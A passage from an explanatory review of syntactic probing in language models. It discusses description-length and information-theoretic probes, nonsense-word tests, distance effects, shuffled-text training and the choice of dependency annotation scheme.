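The sum runs over all later words. Here yⱼ is the label of word j, hⱼ is the word's vector, and the probability comes from the probe trained on the blocks before that word.

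If eight words each have one of four possible labels, sending the labels without a probe takes 16 bits. The first block has two words and takes 4 bits. With one set of vectors, the probe learns the pattern quickly. It gives each correct label a probability of 0.5 for the next two words, which takes 2 bits, and 0.9 for the last four, which takes about 0.6 bits, for a total of about 6.6. With another set of vectors, these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5, and the total is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 bits. With enough further examples, the two probes might reach equal accuracy, but their code lengths would still differ because one needed more examples to reach it.

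Voita and Titov applied this method to Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment. On ELMo's first layer, encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits and encoding the random ones took 515. On ELMo's context-free vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they took 302 kilobits to encode, against 173 for the real tags. Accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten probe settings they tried, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

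A second coding method, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's parameters, and removes units that take more bits to send than they save. It led to the same conclusions. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 units in the first and 35 in the second for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

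Part of that difference would exist whatever the vectors contained. The random label of a new word type can't be predicted from earlier words, so it must be encoded in full. Real tags follow patterns that also apply to new words. The comparison therefore largely shows what was already known, that English tags are more regular than random ones.

Keeping the labels and changing the vectors is more informative. Voita and Titov did this with several tasks, including naming the grammatical relation between two given words.

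| Vectors | Accuracy | Online code |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 80.9% | 175 kilobits |
| The same, with context mixed in by random weights | 90.3% | 106 kilobits |
| Trained ELMo, layer 1 | 94.0% | 74 kilobits |

The code for the random network is 43% longer than the code for the trained one, so training made the relations easier to learn. Voita and Titov present code length as separating the two networks more clearly than accuracy, which differs by 3.7 points. But by both measures, randomly mixed context provides most of the benefit of trained context on this task. It saves 69 of the 101 kilobits that trained context saves, or 68%, and brings 72% of the gain in accuracy.

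Researchers who measure description length also have to choose a type of probe and a way of training it. Results were stable across ten probe settings, but all ten used ordinary multilayer networks. As with control tasks, the probes in these experiments predicted separate labels from ELMo, not whole trees from BERT.

### Can a vector hold more syntax than its sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from information theory. The entropy of a label, H(T), is the average number of bits needed to state it. If R is the vector, H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who has the vector. The mutual information is the difference:

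I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

No one can compute H(T | R) directly, but the average number of bits that a trained probe's predictions leave unresolved is an upper limit on it. A better probe gives a lower and therefore closer limit, so on this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. The distinction between finding the structure and learning the task disappears, because only whether the vector determines the label matters.

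The difficulty is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, according to which a computation cannot add information about anything outside its input. For a sentence S and any function f,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot hold more information about the parse tree T than the sentence does. Two different sentences almost certainly get different vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The same inequality then gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)), so the vectors hold exactly as much information about the tree as the sentence does.

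The same proof applies to a BERT with random weights, as long as it also gives different sentences different vectors. So if probing means measuring mutual information, we know without an experiment that the trained and untrained networks will score the same. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that looking for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical" under this definition.

They still estimated how much information BERT adds to fastText, which, like GloVe, stores one fixed vector per word. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep networks and kept the best. One task was to label dependency edges in 11 languages with multilingual BERT. In English, the labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits. FastText leaves 1.00 bit unresolved and BERT leaves 0.45, a gain of 0.55 bits, or 12% of the entropy. In the other ten languages, the gain ranged from 1.2% to 8.7%.

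FastText had left only 1.00 bit of information to gain, and BERT supplied more than half of it. Their summary, that BERT holds at most 12% more information than a simple baseline, makes this contribution sound trivial.

More importantly, the probe in this task only labels edges it is given. Its input is a word's vector and the vector of that word's head. Someone who knows that "the" attaches to "chef" can call it a determiner without seeing the sentence. The hard part of the chef sentence is working out that "was" belongs with "chef" and not with "store", and this experiment skips that step. The structural probe, by contrast, finds edges and ignores labels, and context-free vectors are nearly useless for finding edges. The 12% figure is therefore poor evidence about whether BERT encodes trees.

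In the part-of-speech experiments, the estimate of mutual information was lower for BERT than for fastText in six of the 11 languages. The true value cannot be lower, because one can recover the word from its BERT vector and look up its fastText vector. Pimentel's group attributed the low estimates to the difficulty of learning such a mapping from limited data. So in practice, even their powerful probes measured how easily they could extract the information. The group urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" and study that instead.

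Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, extended the approach from labels to whole dependency trees, without directions or relation names. They gave each word a second vector that reflects its neighbours in the tree, and trained a small network to estimate how much information BERT's vectors share with these tree vectors. They scaled the result so that random vectors score 0 and the tree vectors themselves score 1. They report that BERT encodes much of the syntactic structure, but less of a graph that represents meaning. The estimate is the network's score on its own training sentences, so memorisation could inflate it, but random vectors scored close to zero. The data processing argument applies here too. Any two sets of vectors that preserve the sentence have the same true mutual information with the tree, so differences between their estimates come from what the network extracts.

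### Information for a limited reader

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh, Liang and Manning (2021) answer Pimentel's group with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information does not account for the computation needed to break the code. For any real reader, the readable version is more useful. Deciphering is therefore valuable even though it adds no mutual information, and BERT may do something similar to a sentence. Hewitt and his colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

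They build on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which restricts the reader to a fixed set of functions, V. The usable information in a vector R about a label Y is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here H_V(Y | R) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains when the best function in V predicts Y from the vector R, and H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without the vector. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R), is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the information a linear classifier can use if V contains only linear classifiers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a vector may hold plenty of information about a label in such a non-linear form that a linear classifier can use little of it.

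Computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply to it, and networks can differ in how much they hold. Hewitt's group imagines a code that gives every sentence its own number. That number has as much mutual information with the parse tree as BERT's vectors do, but a linear probe could extract almost none of it.

For the structural probe, V is the set of functions that multiply vectors by a matrix B and then measure squared distance. Hewitt and Manning's results therefore mean that syntactic distances are far more usable by these functions in BERT's vectors than in the baselines. The probe certainly learned something from the treebank, because training had to find B. But the same training on the baselines did not produce a B that worked as well. This is the most satisfactory answer to the objection so far, though it changes the question from whether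 BERT has syntax to which functions can extract it.

The theory does not determine which V to use, and Hewitt and colleagues tell researchers to choose it on other grounds. BERT's design is one reason to choose linear maps. An attention head multiplies a query by a key to get a bilinear score, so the next layer can easily use information that a linear map can extract, though it may not do so.

Usable information is also harder to calculate with. For ordinary entropies, H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X). *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* acknowledges that this equation does not generally hold for its version of entropy, so researchers cannot simply add up the contributions of separate properties.

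### What the vectors add to a baseline

Researchers usually compare vectors with a baseline by subtracting the baseline's score from the vectors' score, and Hewitt's group showed how this can mislead. Suppose 90 out of 100 words have the same part of speech in every sentence, while the other 10 could each be a noun or a verb. From the words alone, a probe gets the 90 right and about half of the 10, or 95 in all. If a vector encodes only the part of speech of the 10 ambiguous words, a probe on that vector gets those 10 right and must guess the other 90. If 30 of those guesses are right, it scores 40. Subtraction gives −55, although the vector encodes exactly the information that the words alone don't provide.

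Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is a probe's performance. The first probe gets the baseline and the vector side by side, and the second gets the baseline and a row of zeros. In the example, the difference is 100 − 95 = 5. Subtracting the two scores addresses the worry behind control tasks more directly than random labels do, because both probes can memorise labels by word type and the benefit of doing so largely cancels out.

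Hewitt and colleagues used a linear probe to measure how much context adds to naming the relation between a word and its head word, with ELMo's context-free vectors as the baseline. The first layer added 1.00 bit per word and the second 0.87. Simple subtraction had given 0.99 and 0.81, so it somewhat understated the second layer's contribution. These gains are larger than the 0.55 bits that Pimentel's group found for BERT. The data and models differ, but the main reason may be that this probe gets only the dependent's vector, so context has more to contribute. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the input layer fades. The experiments covered labels and sentiment but did not test for trees.

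*Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together instead of looking for the one right probe. A probe lies on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose complexity is the number of hidden units. A linear probe with 97.2% accuracy and a probe with 1,000 hidden units and 97.3% would both be on the frontier. A probe with 500 units and 97.1% would not, because the linear one is both simpler and more accurate. Researchers can then compare two sets of vectors by their whole frontiers, or by the area under each frontier if they set an upper limit on complexity.

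Hewitt and Manning had already plotted such a curve by varying the number of rows in B. But the measure of complexity is also open to dispute. Measured by rank, a matrix with few rows is simple, but it may still have tens of thousands of parameters.

### Predicting the vectors from the syntax

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that reconstructs a model's vectors from descriptions of each word. Its score is the share of the variation in the vectors that remains unexplained:

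unexplained variance = squared error of the reconstruction / total squared variation

They then remove a group of descriptions and measure how much this share grows. The regression takes the syntactic analysis as input, so it cannot score well by learning to parse.

For BERT, one group of descriptions was syntactic, from an automatic parser, and the other consisted of fastText vectors. Removing either group made the reconstruction worse, and removing the fastText vectors had the larger effect. RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT gave similar results. Shen and colleagues conclude that associations between words and grammar cannot fully account for the syntax that ordinary probes find.

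For BERT, that conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the syntactic group included the word's position and the length of the sentence as well as the part of speech, the relation label and two measures of tree depth. BERT's starting vectors include position by design, so removing this group would make the reconstruction worse even if BERT had learned no syntax.

The authors acknowledge that the comparison between the two groups is also uncertain, because richer descriptions explain more. In a test on a speech model, cutting fastText vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 left only about 57% of their contribution. Each description also covers only one word, and knowing a word's depth is not enough to identify the word it attaches to. A stronger test of the claim about trees would put position in its own group and add a description of each word's head word.

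## Syntax or its correlates: nonsense words, nearby words and familiar words

Position, related meanings and familiar word combinations are among the things that usually accompany syntax without being syntax. A probe that relied on them would still get its information from BERT's vectors, so showing that the probe had not learned to parse by itself would not rule out that it relied on them.

In 1957, Noam Chomsky separated grammar from meaning with the sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously". It makes no sense, and "green ideas" was hardly a familiar phrase, but English speakers can tell its structure. "Ideas" is the subject of "sleep", "colourless" and "green" modify "ideas", and "furiously" modifies "sleep". Linking each word to the next still gets three of these four edges right, missing only the one between "colourless" and "ideas". Nonsense sentences can therefore reveal whether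 a probe relies on meaning or familiar word pairs, but a test for nearness needs sentences whose related words are far apart.

### Jabberwocky sentences

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* turned Chomsky's idea into a test set of sentences containing pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. The authors named the sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took one-syllable pseudowords from a database, kept a subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility, and added regular English endings by rule, which produced 1,361 different forms.

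They then replaced words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a Universal Dependencies treebank of online text, wherever they had a pseudoword of the same detailed grammatical class, such as plural noun or present participle. "The dogs are chasing a ball" might become "The plams are vonking a drief" (these pseudowords are invented for illustration). Words like "the" and "are" stay, and the syntax tree doesn't change, so the original annotation can still be used for scoring.

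Using the large BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, the authors trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of the test set. With the perceptron probe, UUAS was on average 15.4 points lower on the nonsense sentences across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points above its best comparable baseline on those sentences. That baseline combined fastText vectors with BERT's position vectors, so it had information about each word and its position but not about the rest of the sentence.

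The structural probe gave less favourable results on the distance correlation. BERT's lead over the majority baseline, which draws the same tree for every sentence of a given length, shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation dropped to 0.580, just below the 0.584 for a simple chain.

The 53% reduction in BERT's lead over the majority baseline is large partly because the lead was small to begin with. The baseline ignores the words and scores the same on both versions, so the reduction comes entirely from a drop of 0.041 in BERT's correlation. BERT's 20.4-point lead in UUAS is better evidence that something remains when the meaning is gone, although it comes from a different probe.

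The authors concluded that existing probes use meaning, so researchers should not cite them as evidence about syntax alone. They did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the probes had never been trained on Jabberwocky sentences and the fault could lie in the probes instead of the models. A fairer test would also train the probes on such sentences, but that would have required more pseudowords than the authors had.

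Any parser would probably do somewhat worse on pseudowords, however good its grammar, because the structure of a sentence sometimes depends on what its words mean. In "She ate pasta with cheese", "with cheese" modifies "pasta", while in "She ate pasta with chopsticks", "with chopsticks" modifies "ate". If pseudowords replace the nouns, nobody can tell which structure is meant, but the parser is still scored against the original one in the treebank. The study does not estimate how much of the 15.4-point drop comes from sentences like this.

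### Real words in nonsensical sentences

Pseudowords also remove information that linguists would count as grammatical. English speakers know that "devour" takes an object and "sleep" normally does not, but they don't know whether "vonk" takes one. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) kept this information by replacing words with other real words.

Their program replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words that occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to their head word and the same kinds of dependents. For example, it replaces a verb that has a subject and an object only with another verb that has both somewhere in the treebank. Further rules correct word endings and details such as "a" and "an". Annotators judged about 78% of the resulting English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an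 earlier method that ignored dependencies.

Arps and his co-authors trained the linear probe for complete trees that Müller-Eberstein's group had designed, then tested it on original and altered sentences. The table shows how often the probe found the correct head word, in percent, and how many percentage points its accuracy fell on the altered sentences. Multilingual GPT is a left-to-right model.

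| Language | Multilingual BERT | Loss | Multilingual GPT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

In English, the probe on multilingual BERT kept about 95% of its score. Both models were much worse at predicting the altered sentences, which shows that the replacements broke up the usual word combinations. Even on the altered sentences, context-free vectors and untrained networks did far worse than the trained models, so the probe was not relying on word types alone.

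These losses are much smaller than those in the Jabberwocky experiment, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, probes and scores. Arps and colleagues also tried choosing replacements by part of speech without regard to dependencies, and the probe did worse than on their regular altered sentences. This suggests that some of the loss in the Jabberwocky experiment came from missing information about how particular words combine, and not only from missing meaning.

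The method removes associations between particular words, but it keeps information about the grammatical roles each word usually has. Each new word has already appeared in the same kind of syntactic position, so a probe can still benefit from the fact that a certain noun is often a subject.

Larger models also seem to process nonsense and ordinary English with many of the same components. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) tested six models with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model ten sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable and asked it to judge another. Some sets of sentences followed ordinary grammar, while others followed artificial rules based on counting, such as inserting "doesn't" at a fixed position.

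For each set, the researchers found the 1% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The units for different ordinary grammars overlapped strongly with one another but much less with those for the counting rules. When they replaced every English word with a nonsense word, many of the same units were again in the top 1%. Fixing the units for ordinary English at their average values lowered accuracy on the nonsense versions too. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that these units respond mainly to structure and only slightly to meaning. They contrast this with people, whose language areas are less active for Jabberwocky sentences than for normal ones.

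Their sentences are too simple to establish that the structure is a tree. They made ordinary sentences unacceptable by swapping the last two words, which turns "a woman reads a chapter" into "a woman reads chapter a". A model can reject this sentence just because "a" comes last. The same shortcut works with nonsense words, since a model can learn from the ten examples which word never ends an acceptable sentence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models' processing is independent of meaning than that it is hierarchical.

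### Nearby words

Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) tested what makes probes fail on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained the structural probe and their own polar probe on the English Web Treebank, then checked whether each true edge appeared in the probe's tree. They related the result to the linear distance between the edge's two words, the depth of the head word in the tree, and the surprisal of each word.

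The surprisal of a word is −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives the word in its context, so unexpected words have high surprisal. If probes mainly detected familiar phrases, they should do badly on edges between unexpected words.

In natural text, surprisal had little effect on the probe's accuracy, which fell with linear distance and with depth. For head words at a depth of ten, the trained probe did no better than the model's raw vectors. Because the three properties are related, the team also trained a classifier to predict the probe's successes from all three together. Distance and depth were again the best predictors.

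Natural sentences differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences from templates. Some put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". These sentences contain no other noun that could be the verb's subject, yet accuracy had already fallen by about 40 percentage points when the linear distance between subject and verb was three. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

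Other sentences contained centre-embedded clauses, which are clauses placed in the middle of another clause:

"The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves."

The fox protects the cat, the cat chases the mouse, and the mouse moves. Each subject is one edge away from its verb in the tree, but the three pairs differ in other respects:

| Subject and verb | Linear distance | Depth of the verb |
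|---|---|---|
| fox, protects | 1 | 4 |
| cat, chases | 5 | 2 |
| mouse, moves | 9 | 0 |

"Moves" is the root. "Mouse" attaches to it, "chases" attaches to "mouse" as the verb of a relative clause, "cat" attaches to "chases", and so on down to "fox". If depth mattered most, the probe should do best on "mouse" and "moves". If linear distance mattered most, it should do best on "fox" and "protects". The probe was most accurate on the innermost pair in such sentences, so linear distance mattered more than depth. A chain linking each word to the next would also get that pair right, but it would wrongly link "chases" to "moves", which are neighbours in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree.

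Depth still had an effect separate from linear distance. The innermost subject and verb are always neighbours, but each extra level of embedding adds two to the verb's depth, taking it from 2 to 4 to 6. Accuracy on this pair fell as embedding increased. The raw vectors did as well as the trained probes here, which the team attributed to the two words being neighbours.

The polar probe also made errors when a noun came between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves". It did better when the two nouns differed in number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", where the verb's ending rules out "cats" as the subject. The second noun is equally close to the verb in both sentences, so nearness cannot explain the difference, and the probe must also be using information about number, which is relevant to grammar. It made more errors when the verb form was ungrammatical.

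Despite these failures, the probes found syntactic links much more accurately overall than the raw vectors or a baseline that used only word positions. A map that preserved only the nearness of words would not do this.

Because surprisal had a weak effect, the researchers expected probes to handle nonsense better than long or deep dependencies. The Jabberwocky results seem to conflict with this, but the two tests remove different information. The model has learned the part of speech and typical uses of a real word, even an unexpected one, whereas for a pseudoword it has only the spelling and context. Surprisal is also only an indirect measure of how strongly two particular words are associated, because it measures how well the whole context predicts a word.

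Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the effect of distance. Most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probe is trained on far fewer distant pairs. The models may also encode syntax in a way that no linear map can recover fully, or they may sometimes fail to encode it at all. The team proposes training future probes on controlled sentences with more long and deep dependencies. If the effect persisted after such training, a shortage of examples would be a less likely explanation.

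### Different relations, different head words

Averages over all edges at a given distance can hide differences between grammatical relations. In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues published separate structural-probe scores for 42 relations in the *Wall Street Journal* treebank. They tested BERT-base, two newer models of its type (DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT), and the left-to-right models GPT-2 and GPT-J. A relation's score is the share of its edges that appear in the probe's trees.

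Fixed expressions such as "as well as" and passive auxiliaries such as "was" in "was eaten" ranked near the top, while adverbial clauses ranked near the bottom. Frequency does not explain this difference, because the development set contains 293 edges for adverbial clauses and 286 for passive auxiliaries.

Linear distance explains much more. For most relations, accuracy declined roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, so it fell about as much from one word to two as from four to eight. But in BERT-base, accuracy hardly declined for the link between a verb and its complement clause, as between "think" and "needs" in "I think he needs cookies", although these links cover the widest range of distances. A probe that relied on nearness alone should have become less accurate on these links too as the distance grew.

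The study then fitted one equation to the scores of all 42 relations in BERT-base, giving more weight to those with more edges:

predicted score = 1.045 − 0.252 M + 0.163 S − 0.082 H

For each relation, M is the mean of the natural logarithm of linear distance, S is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and H measures the diversity of head words. Doubling every distance would raise M by ln 2, or about 0.69, and lower the predicted score by about 17 percentage points. The coefficient of S is positive, so relations with more varied distances score higher for the same M. The paper attributes this to their larger share of short edges.

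To measure H, Vigneaux and colleagues used a similarity-aware entropy. Ordinary entropy counts "ate" and "devoured" as entirely different, although their vectors are alike and a probe might treat them alike. The adjusted version is

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ [ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y) ]

where p(x) is the share of the relation's edges whose head word is x. Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words' fastText vectors, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones.

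Suppose a relation has only two head words, each in half of its edges. If the words are unrelated, the inner sum is 0.5 for both, and H is 1 bit, the same as the ordinary entropy. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and H is about 0.15 bits. In the equation, each additional bit lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

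Together, the three quantities explain 74% of the variance between relations in BERT-base and 61% to 75% in the other models. When the researchers measured similarity with BERT's vectors instead of fastText's, the share was 71%.

The authors see the effect of head-word diversity as a sign of the "limitations (or at least difficulties) of abstraction" in language models. They reason that an abstract rule covers many different cases equally well. If BERT represented "subject of" as a relation independent of the words involved, the probe should find it as easily with a varied set of verbs as with a few similar ones.

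That inference is plausible, but diversity may also reflect ambiguity, since a relation with varied head words often involves a real choice of head. A prepositional phrase can attach to a noun or a verb, as the pasta sentences show, while a determiner nearly always attaches to a noun. Some relations would therefore be harder to parse even for a system with perfectly abstract rules. The equation compares whole relations, so the 74% does not mean that distance and diversity determine which individual edges the probe finds. Some of the difficulty may also come from the probe, because the study trained only one per layer, and its single matrix has to handle all these head words.

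Another result is hard to explain only by how particular words are usually used. The researchers grouped the relations by how their scores changed with distance, without using any grammatical information. Relations in which a function word modifies a noun mostly fell into one group, and relations headed by verbs mostly fell into the other. The split is imperfect but resembles distinctions linguists draw.

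### Models trained on shuffled sentences

These experiments all change or sort the test sentences, but Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, changed the training text. They shuffled the words within every sentence of a corpus of books and Wikipedia, then trained versions of RoBERTa-base on it from scratch. Such a model can learn that "chef" and "restaurant" occur together, but it rarely sees them in a grammatical order. For other versions, they kept groups of up to four words intact. For one baseline, they used no sentences and drew words at random according to their frequency.

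After further training on ordinary sentences for specific tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, the model first trained on fully shuffled sentences was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than the normal one. Sinha's team concluded that models like BERT succeed mostly because they learn which words occur together, not because they rediscover grammar.

They also trained two kinds of probe to find the head word of each word in the *Wall Street Journal* treebank. The probes received sentences in their normal order, whatever text the model had been trained on. The table shows the percentage of correct head words.

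| Training text of the model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 87.0 | 66.5 |
| Shuffled, groups of four words kept | 85.6 | 66.5 |
| Shuffled word by word | 79.4 | 57.2 |
| Random words | 80.1 | 57.3 |

The result in the last row is a serious problem for this kind of probe. The model trained on random words never saw a sentence, so it cannot have learned English syntax, but the non-linear probe still finds 80% of the head words. The model passes on the identity and position of each word, and the probe learns from the treebank how to parse. Only about seven of the 87 percentage points in the first row depend on training the model on real sentences.

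The structural probe is more restricted, and its baselines score much lower, so these figures do not apply to it. They also do not show that ordinary pretraining teaches no grammar. The probes largely failed to detect a difference that appeared when Sinha and colleagues tested the models without a probe, on choosing between singular and plural verbs. The normal model chose correctly 91% of the time and the fully shuffled one 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

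Shuffling also removed less information about word order than it seemed to. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, pointed out that Sinha's team had shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces. The pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order, so the model could learn from them what it means for two tokens to be neighbours. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

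A linear classifier using the fully shuffled model's vectors correctly identified which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence about 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for a model without position vectors. When Ravishankar and colleagues probed for dependencies, the shuffled model came closest to the normal one on those between neighbouring words. This fits the idea that it had learned something about nearness but little about longer connections. The shuffled model also did clearly worse on tasks that depend on who did what to whom. It scored 55.7% on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, compared with 62.9% for the normal model.

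In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues applied the structural probe to the fully shuffled model and reported a far larger gap. The model's UUAS was 9.3 at its best layer, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. The effects of distance and head-word diversity also disappeared or changed sign. They took this as evidence that neither their scoring method nor the treebank itself produces the effects seen in the other models.

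The score of 9.3 is suspiciously low. Randomly drawn trees would get about the same, even though a chain linking each word to the next gets almost half of the edges right and Ravishankar and colleagues had shown that word order can be read from the same model's vectors. The score is just as low at the input layer, where Hewitt and Manning had obtained 26.8 from ELMo's context-free vectors, which have no position information. A technical fault, such as matching vectors to the wrong words, would explain these results at least as well as the shuffled training. The retest did not include an ordinary RoBERTa, which would have revealed such a fault. Until someone repeats it with that control, the comparison is weak evidence in BERT's favour.

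### Do human readers have the same trouble?

Sensitivity to distance, interference and meaning does not disprove knowledge of syntax, because people show it too. Readers find a sentence harder when a word is far from its head word, and speakers make errors like "The key to the cabinets are". Few people understand a sentence with three levels of centre-embedding on first reading. Linguists distinguish knowing a rule from being able to apply it under difficult conditions, so they do not conclude from such difficulty that English speakers lack the grammar of relative clauses.

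People also do worse without meaning. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022) reports that humans and BERT make broadly similar agreement errors in such sentences, especially when another noun interferes, though losing meaning generally hurts BERT more. Ravishankar and colleagues review brain research that suggests people also rely on related words being close together. The brain's language areas responded about as strongly to scrambled sentences as to normal ones if words that belong together stayed close. When the scrambling moved them far apart, the response dropped to the level for a list of unconnected words.

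So a decline in accuracy does not by itself refute the claim that BERT encodes syntax. But the comparison with people supports the claim only if the failures are alike in kind and degree, and some are not. Readers easily understand sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", which the polar probe mostly parses wrongly. Diego-Simón and colleagues call the resemblance to humans superficial for this reason. The usual explanation for human difficulty, limited memory for earlier words, also does not easily apply to BERT. BERT processes all the words of a sentence together, and the probe has direct access to every vector, whether the words are one position apart or nine.

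How damaging this is depends on how one defines encoding syntax. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* follows the tradition that defines grammar as separate from meaning, and by that standard a score on ordinary sentences cannot show whether a model encodes syntax. Manning and colleagues' claim was about recovering the trees of ordinary sentences, where meaning, nearness and grammar normally agree. The probe's use of all three matters less for that claim than for their statement that the models "know about" syntactic relations, because someone who knows what a subject is can find it even when the nearest noun is the wrong one.

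## Which grammar is being recovered?

What counts as a subject or a head word also depends on which grammar is used. Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on Stanford Dependencies, while most of the multilingual studies used Universal Dependencies (UD). A high score could therefore mean that BERT's vectors match one particular scheme, or that they encode something that several schemes describe in different ways.

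### One phrase, several trees

Linguists disagree about whether the auxiliary or the verb is the head in "has chased the cat from the room", and about how the prepositional phrase attaches. The table compares UD and Stanford Dependencies with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which treats function words like "has" and "from" as heads. Arrows run from each dependent to its head.

| Scheme | Auxiliary | Prepositional phrase |
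|---|---|---|
| UD | has → chased | from → room → chased |
| SUD | chased → has | room → from → chased |
| Stanford | has → chased | room → from → chased |

Phrase structure groups words into nested phrases instead of linking them with edges. It groups "the room" into a noun phrase, combines that with "from" into a prepositional phrase, and places the result inside a larger verb phrase.

UD's choice makes languages look more alike. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, give the Finnish sentence "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta" ("the dog chased the cat from the room"), where the ending of "huoneesta" expresses "from". UD links "room" directly to the verb, so both languages get the same analysis. SUD instead shows the difference in form.

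The choice of scheme affects the score. UD and SUD share four of the five edges in "chased the cat from the room", so a probe that produced a perfect SUD tree would have a UUAS of 80 against UD. Its unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words with the correct head, would be only 67, because "from" and "room" have different heads in the two schemes.

Hewitt and Manning argued that distances depend less on such choices. In a 20-word sentence, switching this prepositional phrase from UD to SUD changes 51 of the 190 distances by one edge each. These are the distances between the phrase's three words and the other 17. This supports their defence of the distance correlation, but the UUAS is still sensitive to the choice, and the distances would change more in a sentence with several auxiliaries and prepositions.

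### UD fits better, but its trees are flatter

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes on UD trees and on SUD versions of the same trees in 13 languages. They combined the distance and depth probes to get directed trees from multilingual BERT and ELMo. They scored these trees by UAS.

Most languages fitted UD better than SUD. UD's average lead in BERT peaked at 3 points in layer 7 and was 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the lead exceeded 10 points in the layers where the probe did best. Basque fitted SUD somewhat better, while Finnish, Korean and Turkish fitted neither clearly better.

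One explanation is that BERT links content words directly. In SUD, the probe has to determine whether "from" attaches to "chased" or to "cat". In UD, it has to make the same choice for "room", yet it did no worse on nouns in UD than in SUD.

The shape of the trees could also explain UD's lead. The longest path from the root to another word averages 4.2 edges in UD and 5.9 in SUD. In Japanese it grows from 4.4 to 8.2, while in Korean it hardly changes. Across the languages, this increase correlated with UD's lead at 0.82. Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that probes do worse on edges deep in a tree, so the probe may simply handle flatter trees better.

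Kulmizev and colleagues checked whether SUD is harder to parse in general. Full parsers built on BERT scored 89.9 on UD and 89.6 on SUD, an insignificant difference. But unlike the probe, a full parser adjusts BERT's weights and does not have to express a tree as squared distances, so this check does not rule out an effect of the probe. In their later paper, Kulmizev and Nivre call the study a "cautionary tale" and attribute the differences to a mixture of tree shape, probe design, annotation and word structure.

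A lead of 3 or 4 points is also small compared with the gap of more than 20 points that Chi and colleagues found between trained and untrained multilingual BERT. The vectors contain much of what both schemes describe, but these scores give little reason to think that BERT organizes syntax according to either one.

### Perturbed Masking

A probe trained on Universal Dependencies (UD) can only show how well UD fits BERT's representations. To avoid this limitation, *Perturbed Masking* (Wu et al., 2020) extracts trees from BERT without training anything on a treebank.

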